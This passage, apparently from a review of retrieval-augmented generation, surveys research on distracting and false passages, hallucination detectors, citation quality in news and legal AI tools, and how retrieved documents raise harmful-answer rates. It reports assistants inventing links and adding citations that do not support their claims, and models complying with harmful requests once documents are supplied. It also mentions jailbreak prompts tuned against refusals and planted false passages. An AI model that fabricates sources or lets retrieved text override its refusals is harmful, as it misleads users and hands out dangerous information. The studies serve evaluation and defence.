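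The table shows how often three open models answered such questions correctly, measured by exact matching. The last column is for Tao and Agrawal's own method.

| Model | No passage | Passage, ordinary decoding | Passage, context-aware decoding | Passage, No-Worse decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.0% | 36.4% | 26.6% | 46.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 36.2% | 34.2% | 19.8% | 40.0% |

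Distracting passages lowered the accuracy of all three models, and context-aware decoding lowered it much further. Tao and Agrawal also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 with ordinary decoding, on questions that each model had answered correctly without a passage. When given a distracting passage, both models no longer answered some of them correctly.

No-Worse decoding chooses between the model's predictions with and without the retrieved passage, instead of always exaggerating the difference between them. If the two predictions are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the method uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the passage, unless that prediction is uncertain. In that case, which applies to only 1–2% of tokens, it uses a form of context-aware decoding.

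The size of the improvement depends on the grader. When GPT-4o mini graded Llama-3.1-8B's answers on a larger set of questions, accuracy with distracting passages was 51.3% with ordinary decoding and 52.2% with the new method, a gain of 0.9 points, compared with 29.8 points by exact matching. The other two models gained three to four points under GPT-4o mini's grading. Context-aware decoding still did harm under this grader, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 32.5%.

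No-Worse decoding also has a setting for how similar the predictions must be before the method ignores the passage. In a test of a simpler version, a looser setting raised the share of right answers that the model kept when given distracting passages from 87.6% to 94.4%. But accuracy on questions where the passage supplied a missing answer fell from 83.3% to 45.5%. The method also cannot detect false text. On NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted answer 54.6% of the time with No-Worse decoding, compared with 50.6% with ordinary decoding.

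### Measuring the sources of an answer inside the network

Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, including the retrieved text. A feed-forward network then adds more information, and earlier research suggests that these networks store much of what the model learned in training. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used this distinction in *ReDeEP* to investigate why models make unsupported claims even when the retrieved text is accurate and relevant.

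Some attention heads mainly copy, raising the probability that the model will write the token they attend to. To measure the influence of the retrieved text, ReDeEP calculates an external context score, E, for each head as the model writes a token. It averages the internal representations of the 10% of retrieved tokens that the head attends to most, then compares the average with the representation of the last token in the text so far. E is high when the two are similar.

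A second score, the parametric knowledge score P, measures how much each feed-forward network changes the next-token prediction. ReDeEP converts the list of numbers into next-token probabilities just before and just after the network acts. P is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure of difference that equals zero when they are identical. In the library example, a feed-forward network that moved the prediction from the retrieved "5" toward the more common "6" would have a high P.

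Sun and colleagues combined the scores as follows:

H = α × (sum of P over selected feed-forward networks) − β × (sum of E over selected copying heads)

The weights α and β are positive, and this α is unrelated to the one in context-aware decoding. A high H predicts an unsupported claim. The score for the whole response is the average of H over all tokens. A faster version computes the scores for whole passages of the source and the response.

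In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average E for supported responses than for responses with unsupported claims. The later feed-forward networks had a higher P when claims were unsupported. In 77.5% of the cases with unsupported claims, the heads had attended to the right part of the source, so the model usually lost the information later in its computation.

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of 32 copying heads with random noise and amplified five feed-forward networks tenfold. Both changes reduced the model's ability to predict supported responses more than the same changes to neighboring components did. This is good evidence that the components affect whether the model can reproduce supported text. It is less direct evidence that they cause ordinary unsupported claims, because the changes were much more drastic than those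 in normal use.

Sun and colleagues compared ReDeEP with 13 other detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random response with unsupported claims than to a random response without them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the better of ReDeEP's two versions and the best competing detector on two sets of responses, RAGTruth and Dolly.

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other |
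|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

On RAGTruth, the lead is small for the two Llama-2 models. Both scores contribute to the result. For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, E alone reached 0.710 and P alone reached 0.618, while the two together reached 0.746. Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads and feed-forward networks separately for each model and dataset. One version for Llama-3-8B used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward networks, which fits poorly with the idea that a few late ones are responsible.

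The same scores can also guide a correction. Sun and colleagues' method, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), computes H as the model writes. When H exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above one (5 on RAGTruth) and the output of the selected feed-forward networks by a number below one (0.2 on RAGTruth).

The evidence for AARF is much weaker than the evidence for the detector. GPT-4o judged whether the answer written with or without AARF was more truthful, and Sun and colleagues conclude from its choices that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". They do not report how many unsupported claims AARF removed. The instructions to GPT-4o also labeled the two answers "AARF" and "Baseline", which could have influenced its choices. Since AARF strengthens copying, it would probably make a model more likely to repeat a false passage, but the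 experiments did not test this because they all used accurate text.

### Two later detectors

ReDeEP needs access to a model's internal computation, which companies that sell access to their models usually do not provide. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a stand-in. The small model processes the source and an answer written by another model, and a classifier trained on the small model's E and P scores predicts which sentences are unsupported. The system flags an answer if the classifier marks any of its sentences as unsupported.

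Tan and colleagues tested this on financial questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. A detector's recall is the share of answers with unsupported claims that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged answers that contain such claims. F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 62.9% | 94.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 91.7% | 66.3% | 76.9% |
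| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94.3% | 39.8% | 55.9% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation tool that uses GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 77.1% | 76.2% |

InterpDetect nearly matched GPT-5's F1 with a far smaller model, but about 37 of every 100 answers it flagged were false alarms. It would work better as a first filter before a more careful check than as the final check. The labels came from an automatic detector and were confirmed by at least one of two language models, so part of the measured accuracy may reflect agreement between automated systems.

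The results also complicate ReDeEP's explanation. In Qwen3-0.6B, Tan and colleagues did not find the link between copying heads and E that Sun and colleagues had found in Llama, so they used all heads. Since Qwen3-0.6B did not write the GPT-4.1 mini answers, its scores can help predict whether an answer is supported but cannot explain why GPT-4.1 mini made an error.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, instead trace which earlier text contributed to each part of an answer. Their detector, SIRG, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the network from each token the model writes and divides the credit for it among the earlier tokens. SIRG then splits the source and the answer into fragments, such as sentences, and ignores words that carry little meaning, such as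 "the". To score an earlier fragment's influence on a later one, it averages the credit that each word in the earlier fragment received from the later fragment's remaining words, then takes the highest average. It uses these scores to build a graph in which arrows connect each fragment of the answer to the fragments that influenced it most.

Hu and colleagues found that unsupported fragments drew more on earlier parts of the answer and less on the retrieved text. In their method, a small language model receives each fragment with its main sources and labels it as supported or unsupported. This gives the model sentences to compare, whereas ReDeEP provides only scores.

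On RAGTruth, SIRG had an F1 of 76.6% for responses from Llama-7B and 81.8% for those from Llama-13B. The best competing detector, which also used relevance propagation but without the graph, reached 73.5% and 75.9%. Hu and colleagues did not compare SIRG with ReDeEP, so their results do not show which is better. SIRG is slow because it works backward through the network for every token of the answer.

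SIRG flags an answer when its share of unsupported fragments exceeds a limit that users can set. For Llama-13B, every supported answer passed at a limit of 40%, but only 72.9% of the answers that passed were supported.

All three detectors judge an answer only against the retrieved text, so they may pass one that repeats a false passage.

### When one passage is false

In August 2026, Setiawan tested whether models can abstain when the retrieved text is false. The test used three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any further training. Each question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

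- **Supportive:** all five places held passages from the correct source, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three places held correct passages, and two held passages on a similar topic without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages were on a similar topic, and none contained the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supported a false answer, and the other four contained no answer.

The model was supposed to answer in the supportive and degraded versions and abstain in the other two.

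Setiawan made each false passage by taking a correct one and replacing every occurrence of the answer with another name, year or number of the same type and similar length. A program checked that the original answer was gone. The procedure worked for 532 of the 1,000 questions. In a sample of 200 altered passages, 13% were visibly broken, for example because the new name did not fit the sentence. Leaving these out did not change the main result.

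Models instructed to abstain did so almost every time when the evidence was missing, but when one passage was false, they still answered 41.6% of the questions on average. The rate ranged from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Of the answers they gave, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct.

The model was instructed to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, but a false passage passes that test and would also pass the test for sufficient context. Step-by-step reasoning did not fix this, because the model still reasoned about whether the passages were sufficient.

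| Method | Answered despite a false passage | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with the model's answer without passages | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check each passage against the answer without passages | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The last two methods start with the instruction to abstain and ask the question a second time without passages. One abstains if the two answers differ and the model is confident in the answer it gave without passages. The other uses a separate model to check whether any passage contradicts that answer. Both avoid many false answers but also discard correct ones. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly with supportive passages, it abstained on 49.8% under the answer comparison and 31.0% under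 the passage check.

Such checks depend on what the model learned in training. On HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the questions when it had no passages, so there was usually nothing to compare. The comparison lowered the share of answers based on false passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%. The check also fails to catch a false passage if the model learned the same error.

Setiawan's standard is demanding. In most cases the models had no way to tell that one passage was false, because the other four did not contradict it and, without passages, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly. Even a correct answer counted as a failure, on the grounds that the model should have recognized unreliable evidence.

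The 12% figure also limits what a model can gain by using its learned knowledge instead of the retrieved passage. If r in the formula above is 0.12, following the passage improves accuracy whenever more than about 11% of the conflicting passages are right, so for small models, ignoring these passages would usually lower accuracy. A more reliable store and a second source are more promising remedies.

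### Conflicting sources

A second source helps only if the model can identify which source is correct. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples in which the supplied texts disagreed. Some examples included false evidence that GPT-5 had written in the style of a research abstract, with citations. Others mixed statements from different dates or added statements that disrupted a chain of reasoning. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

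| Model | False evidence | Statements from different dates | Conflicting reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 68.0% | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54.6% | 61.9% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5% | 19.5% | 24.8% |

The larger models did better than Llama-3.1-8B, but the best of them still gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions with false evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest accuracy of the three large models on these questions, but it ranked first on grounding, the share of claims in a response that the supplied texts support (89.9%, compared with 83.2% for GPT-5).

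Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish conflicting texts from consistent ones. For most types of conflict, the classifiers' AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers. The internal states therefore contain information about the conflict, but this does not show that the model uses it when it writes an answer.

The errors may arise partly because models give too much weight to the first text. To measure this, Yang and colleagues asked models to summarize several texts that deserved equal treatment. They estimated each text's influence from how much it raised the probability of the finished summary. When the texts described different people or things with the same name, the first text accounted for 69.0% of the influence on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries. An equal share would have been about 34%, since there were about three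 texts per question. All seven models favored the first text, and shuffling the order did not remove the bias.

To correct it, Yang and colleagues recorded the model's internal states when it read each text alone and when it read them all together, then pushed the combined states toward the average of the separate ones. With false evidence, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 27.5% to 35.4%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 51.8% to 56.0%. With statements from different dates, Llama's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, but the share of its claims that the texts supported fell from 53.7% to 49.0%.

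A comparison method that pushed Llama to rely more on all the supplied texts raised its accuracy with false evidence to only 31.8%. This suggests that balancing the texts against one another works better than giving them all more weight, though balancing them more evenly would not help if most were false.

### The position of the right passage

Position also matters when only one passage is useful. *Attention Basin* (2025) describes the best-known pattern, "lost in the middle", in which models use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in between. A common remedy is to move the most relevant passages to the beginning and end, but how much this helps varies by model and task.

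Newer models still have this problem. *BERAG* (2026) reports a test with 256 questions about images, in which the position of the correct document varied within a list of 20. Qwen2-VL did poorly when the correct document was fifth to twelfth. The newer Qwen3-VL did better overall but still strongly favored the first four documents. A version trained to process the documents separately and combine the resulting predictions was equally accurate wherever the correct document appeared.

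Tests that move only the correct document may overstate how much position matters in real systems. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that position makes little difference in practical retrieval, where distracting passages also occupy the favored places. A passage gains influence when the retriever ranks it first, whether it is correct or distracting.

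## Citations that do not support the answer

Users usually cannot see which passages a system retrieved, so many products add citations, which are links or references to an answer's sources. A citation helps a reader only if the page exists and supports the claim beside it. Even then, the model may have taken the claim from somewhere else, such as its training data.

### How a system attaches sources

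In one method, the model cites passages as it writes. The software numbers the retrieved passages in the input, and the model is instructed to put the matching number after each claim. For the library question, passage 2 might read "Saturday 10–5", and the model would write "The library closes at 5 p.m. (2)". The software then turns the number into a link.

The model predicts the "2" like any other token, so the number can be wrong. The software can reject a number that matches no passage, but this check does not show whether passage 2 contains the closing time. If the model writes out web addresses instead of numbers, it can produce an address that follows a site's usual pattern but has no page behind it.

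The other method adds citations after the model has written the answer. The system splits the answer into sentences, searches for passages that resemble each one, and attaches the best match if its score is high enough. The software copies each address from the store, so the model cannot invent one. But a close match may not support the sentence. "The library closes at 6 p.m. on Saturdays" closely resembles "The library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays" but contradicts it. A passage found only at this stage also cannot have influenced the answer.

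### Existence, support and reliance

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large test of AI assistants. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT had all produced credible-looking links to pages that did not exist. Some invented links pointed to the broadcasters' own websites. NRK worried that on polarizing topics, readers who followed a dead link might think NRK had removed an article without explanation.

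A citation can point to a real page that does not support the claim. In May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was. The response said that Pope Francis had been elected in March 2013 and was the first pope from Latin America, and it cited Wikipedia's article about Yle. Both statements are true, but that article does not support them. The same response called Francis the current pope, although he had died in April. In another case, ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. The article it cited, from the Swiss broadcaster SRF, said that the EU was reluctant to criticize Hungary.

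It is harder to see whether a model relied on the page it cites. Suppose a model has learned that the library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays and answers without using any retrieved text. The system then finds the town's page, which lists "Saturday 10–5", and attaches it as a citation. The page supports the answer, but the model did not rely on it. If the library later changes its hours and the page is updated to "Saturday 10–4", a model that relied on the page would answer 4 p.m., while this one would still answer 5 p.m., perhaps with a link to the page that contradicts it.

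Researchers can test whether a model relies on a source document by replacing the answer in the document, as in NQ-Swap. If the model's answer changes too, the document influenced it. If the model's answer stays the same, it may have ignored the document or found the original answer in another passage.

Tests of whether citations support an answer often measure citation recall, the share of claims that have a supporting citation, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims. For example, an answer might make five claims, three with one supporting citation each, one with a citation that does not support it, and one with no citation. Its recall is 3/5, or 60%, and its precision is 3/4, or 75%. A system could raise its precision by citing only its safest claims. Neither score measures whether the system relied on the sources it cites.

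An answer can also be wrong even when the cited source supports it. When the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot's response described a vaccine trial as underway in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity used a satirical column as a source on why people hate Tesla, without identifying it as satire.

### Legal research tools

A lawyer needs to know both that a cited case exists and that it says what the answer claims. Legal research companies have advertised RAG as a way to ensure both. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes 2023 marketing in which Casetext described RAG as "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

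Their study was the first preregistered test of such tools: the researchers recorded their plan before collecting results. They tested Lexis+ AI, made by LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each product hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4, but still fell far short of the advertised standard.

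A guarantee about citations can hold even when many answers are wrong. A company can check every case name against its database, but this confirms only that the case exists. According to Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Magesh and Surani distinguish between misrepresenting supplied documents, fabricating precedents and making other false statements. The 17–33% range covers more than invented cases, so it does not show how often the products cited a real case for a claim it did not support. It also dates from May 2024, so it is poor evidence of how current products perform.

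Kim and Lee's own test is newer, but it used a research system instead of a commercial product. They took 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance and compared the system's answers with the officials' replies. The system searched 41,389 chunks of Korean law, re-sorted the results and gave the top 20 chunks to GPT-4o or EXAONE-3.5, a model optimized for Korean. Kim and Lee tried 12 combinations of search method, re-sorting method and model.

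Answers tended to be worse when the search found more of the relevant laws among its first 200 results, and better when the re-sorting step ranked those laws higher. This may be because the model saw only 20 chunks, so a relevant law in 150th place could not help unless the re-sorting step moved it up. These correlations do not establish what caused the errors. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. It compared them with the officials' replies, so the results show how often the answers agreed with an expert. It did not check whether the cited laws supported them.

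### The 2025 test of news assistants

The EBU and BBC study is larger, and its graders checked sources directly. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, they put 30 common questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organizers did not choose them to provoke mistakes.

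In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 responses to these questions without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated several aspects of every response as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader. The project teams then checked that the evidence supported each rating of "significant".

The table shows the percentage of responses with significant issues. The last column covers only the 1,053 responses that contained a direct quote.

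| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Direct quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 11 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 11 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 17 | 12 |

The EBU's headline figure of 20% for accuracy problems counts both factual errors and inaccurate quotes. The four assistants ranged from 18% to 22% on this measure.

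Gemini had the most sourcing problems but the fewest significant factual errors, so a response with bad citations may still be accurate. Gemini accounts for more than half of the significant sourcing problems, and without it the overall rate would fall from 31% to about 18%.

The sourcing rate includes responses with no sources at all, so it is not the share of citations that failed to support a claim. Among Gemini's responses, 42% had no link to a specific page, and 54% contained a sourcing claim that was incorrect or impossible to verify. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, for example, Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

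The prompts may have encouraged these false attributions. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed it by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles. People who ask without such an instruction might see fewer of them. However, broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted those blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access than usual.

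The graders also worked for organizations with a stake in the results. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names guards against bias between products, but journalists could still grade all of them strictly.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of responses with significant issues in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37%. The two rounds used different questions and, for some assistants, different versions of the product, so only part of the change may reflect better models. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the second test, and OpenAI had replaced that model as the default by October 2025.

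### A newer test with harder questions

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still repeating these figures in July 2026. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six newer chatbots with web search from February 9 to 22, 2026. They generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They prompted the chatbots to cite their sources and collected 12,600 answers.

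| Model | Responses with a citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the frequency of citations does not predict accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro but was right less often. Across six models, the rank correlation between citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. But with so few models, the correlation would have needed to be about 0.89 to be significant, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The test also compares chatbots with one another, so it cannot show whether one chatbot's cited answers are more reliable than its uncited ones, which a reader is more likely to want to know.

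The accuracy figures are high partly because the chatbots chose from five options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions and had three language models grade the answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. They also did not grade whether the cited pages supported the answers, so their results cannot show whether sourcing has improved since the EBU's test.

Its error analysis does show how a citation can support an answer that is wrong for the question. Of 1,497 errors, 38.8% arose because the search did not find relevant or sufficient material. In another 32.7%, the chatbot found a page on the right topic that gave different details. One question was about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime sources gave 10–12%, and the chatbot answered from the English sources. A reader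 who followed the link would find the figure there and have no reason to doubt it.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% in each of the other languages. When the chatbots answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, including Hindi news outlets. The gap was partly due to the Hindi questions covering more local stories, but a gap remained when the researchers compared questions on the same topics.

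The chatbots also drew on different sources for the same questions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts automated access to its website, and Suzgun and colleagues suggest that companies that respect the restriction cite it less, so Grok's higher rate need not mean that its search was better. Chatbots without access to the original article may rely on second-hand accounts, which can be correct but leave the reader further from the original reporting.

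Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a smaller project that tracked how answers change over time. Staff at the British fact-checking charity asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. A citation check on one day's response may therefore be a poor guide to the next day's.

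### Whether citations make readers trust wrong answers

A bad citation does more damage if readers trust it without opening the page. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported and does not measure how many citations users check, so it might include someone who opens one link a month.

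A source's name may affect trust even if nobody opens the link. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) suggests, based on survey results, that people trust AI answers only as much as the news brands cited in them. If so, Gemini's false references to CBC News could have made its claims more convincing. Errors can also harm the publisher. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

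Journalists in the EBU study suspected that citations made some answers seem more authoritative than they were. Yle's team described many of the citations as "ceremonial citations", added to suggest thorough research although they did not support the claims. Perplexity, for example, listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in a response about the Gulf of America, but referred to only three of them. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

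These surveys and comments do not establish that citations make readers believe false answers. People who trust AI may be less likely to check its sources. In a controlled experiment, researchers would show randomly assigned groups the same false answer with no citations, irrelevant citations, or citations that appear to support it, and then ask how much they believed it. They would also need to record who opened the links, because citations could reduce trust among readers who check them and increase it among those who don't.

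Checking a response takes more effort than most readers are likely to make. Journalists in the EBU study reported that verifying a single response could take several hours, partly because poor sourcing made the evidence hard to find.

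## Why retrieval can make harmful answers more likely

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but An and colleagues point out that this training mostly uses conversations without retrieved documents. A model may therefore refuse a harmful request sent alone but comply when the same request comes with several pages of retrieved text.

Attackers can steer a model's answers by planting text in the store it retrieves from. But researchers have found that retrieval increases harmful answers even when nobody has tampered with the store, so having the model answer from vetted material may not reduce this risk.

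### Harmful answers after safe documents

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest. Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the questions, in 7 of 16 risk categories. With the paragraphs, the rate rose to 9.2% and the harmful answers covered all 16 categories. Eight of the eleven models showed large increases. Instructing the model to use only the documents, rather than to add its own knowledge, made little difference.

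The table shows how often seven of the models gave a harmful answer. A set of five paragraphs counted as harmful if at least one paragraph in it was harmful.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
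| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents made a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B about four times as likely as safe ones did. But only 5.3% of the document sets were harmful, so most of the harmful answers came after safe documents. Bayes' rule gives the exact share:

P(safe documents | harmful answer) = P(harmful answer | safe documents) × P(safe documents) / P(harmful answer)

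The denominator adds up both ways of getting a harmful answer:

P(harmful answer) = 0.079 × 0.947 + 0.315 × 0.053 = 0.0748 + 0.0167 = 0.0915

Dividing 0.0748 by 0.0915 gives about 82%. If a perfect filter replaced every harmful paragraph with a safe one, and the 7.9% rate held for those questions too, Llama-3-8B's rate would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

The 82% may be somewhat too high, because some harmful paragraphs may have passed as safe when the two labeling models disagreed.

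Gemma-7B probably gave few harmful answers partly because it was bad at finding information in the paragraphs. On harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, it declined to answer 22.2% of the time, while no other model declined more than 4.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rates of harmful answers are better evidence of safety, because it had the highest accuracy on the same harmless questions.

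Retrieval did make one kind of attack less effective. An and colleagues tuned prompts to overcome Llama-3-8B's refusals when it had no documents, and these prompts mostly failed when the system added documents.

### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the model repeats harmful facts contained in some documents. By the calculation above, this could account for only about 18% of Llama-3-8B's harmful answers.

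A model can also use harmless facts in harmful answers. An and colleagues found a case in which a model turned a document about how police track vehicles into advice on evading pursuit. In another case, a model used a document about why some people deny climate change and how to respond to them to write a speech promoting denial.

Summarizing documents may also lead a model to reveal harmful knowledge from its training. A model that has learned to refuse a direct question may treat the same question as a request for a summary when it comes with documents, then fill gaps in them with what it already knows. Models add unsupported claims to ordinary RAG answers in a similar way, but here the added material is dangerous.

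In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests paired with 1,405 real web pages, which ranged from warnings against the act to instructions for it. Even pages that opposed the act raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 25% compared with no page. They conclude that the harmful content came from the model, not the page. But a page of warnings can still contain facts useful for doing harm, so this result does not fully establish whether the models relied on what they had already learned or on harmless facts from the page.

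The length of the input might also matter, since most safety training uses short prompts. An and colleagues found that one document was enough to change a model's behavior and that more documents tended to increase harmful answers. But the extra documents were also relevant to the question, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### A test that separates the causes

To distinguish these explanations, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave models chosen documents instead of relying on a search. They used 346 harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia, and tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions:

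- **No documents:** the model answered from its learned knowledge.
- **Answer present:** the model received a Wikipedia article that contained the harmful answer, at least in part.
- **Same topic:** the articles were about the same subject but did not contain the answer.
- **Random:** the articles were about harmless, unrelated subjects, such as birds and gardens.

A response counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models were most harmful when the answer was present and least harmful with random articles. With same-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without documents, or less so, while Phi was slightly more harmful and Qwen clearly more so.

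Claude Opus 4.7 separately checked whether each response conveyed the specific harmful answer that the question sought. The table shows how often it did.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
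| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents that contain the answer are clearly dangerous, even when they come from an ordinary encyclopedia. The evidence that related documents can also lead a model to reveal what it already learned is strongest for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With articles on the same topic, it said they lacked the information but then answered. It said the same about random articles and did not answer. Yet same-topic articles raised the share of Qwen's responses that conveyed the expected answer only from 15.9% to 17.3%, so much of the added harm probably came from dangerous content other than the expected answer.

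The results with random articles suggest that long input alone does not cause harmful answers. However, the prompt told the models to use only the supplied documents, which gave them an easy reason to decline when those documents covered unrelated topics such as birds. Length might still matter when the documents are relevant. Input length also differed between conditions, since the models received one article in the answer-present condition and usually three in the others.

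These results seem to conflict with those of An and colleagues, who found that several models gave more harmful answers when given safe documents. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests for specialized advice and requests to write harmful content, such as the climate speech. A model can write such a speech from harmless background material, but it can't get a technical detail from an article that lacks it. The choice of models also matters. Four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which includes the one model that clearly became more harmful with same-topic articles.

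### Unwilling or unable to answer

Suppose someone asks two RAG systems how to disable a library's alarm. One replies that it will not help with a break-in, and the other replies that its documents do not mention the alarm. Both responses are safe, but the second system may give full instructions once someone adds the alarm manual to its documents.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with same-topic articles and even more common with random ones, so the low rates of harm in these conditions are partly because the models couldn't answer. The answer-present condition better tests whether the models are willing to answer harmful questions. All five models could use the documents, since they correctly answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions when a document contained the answer.

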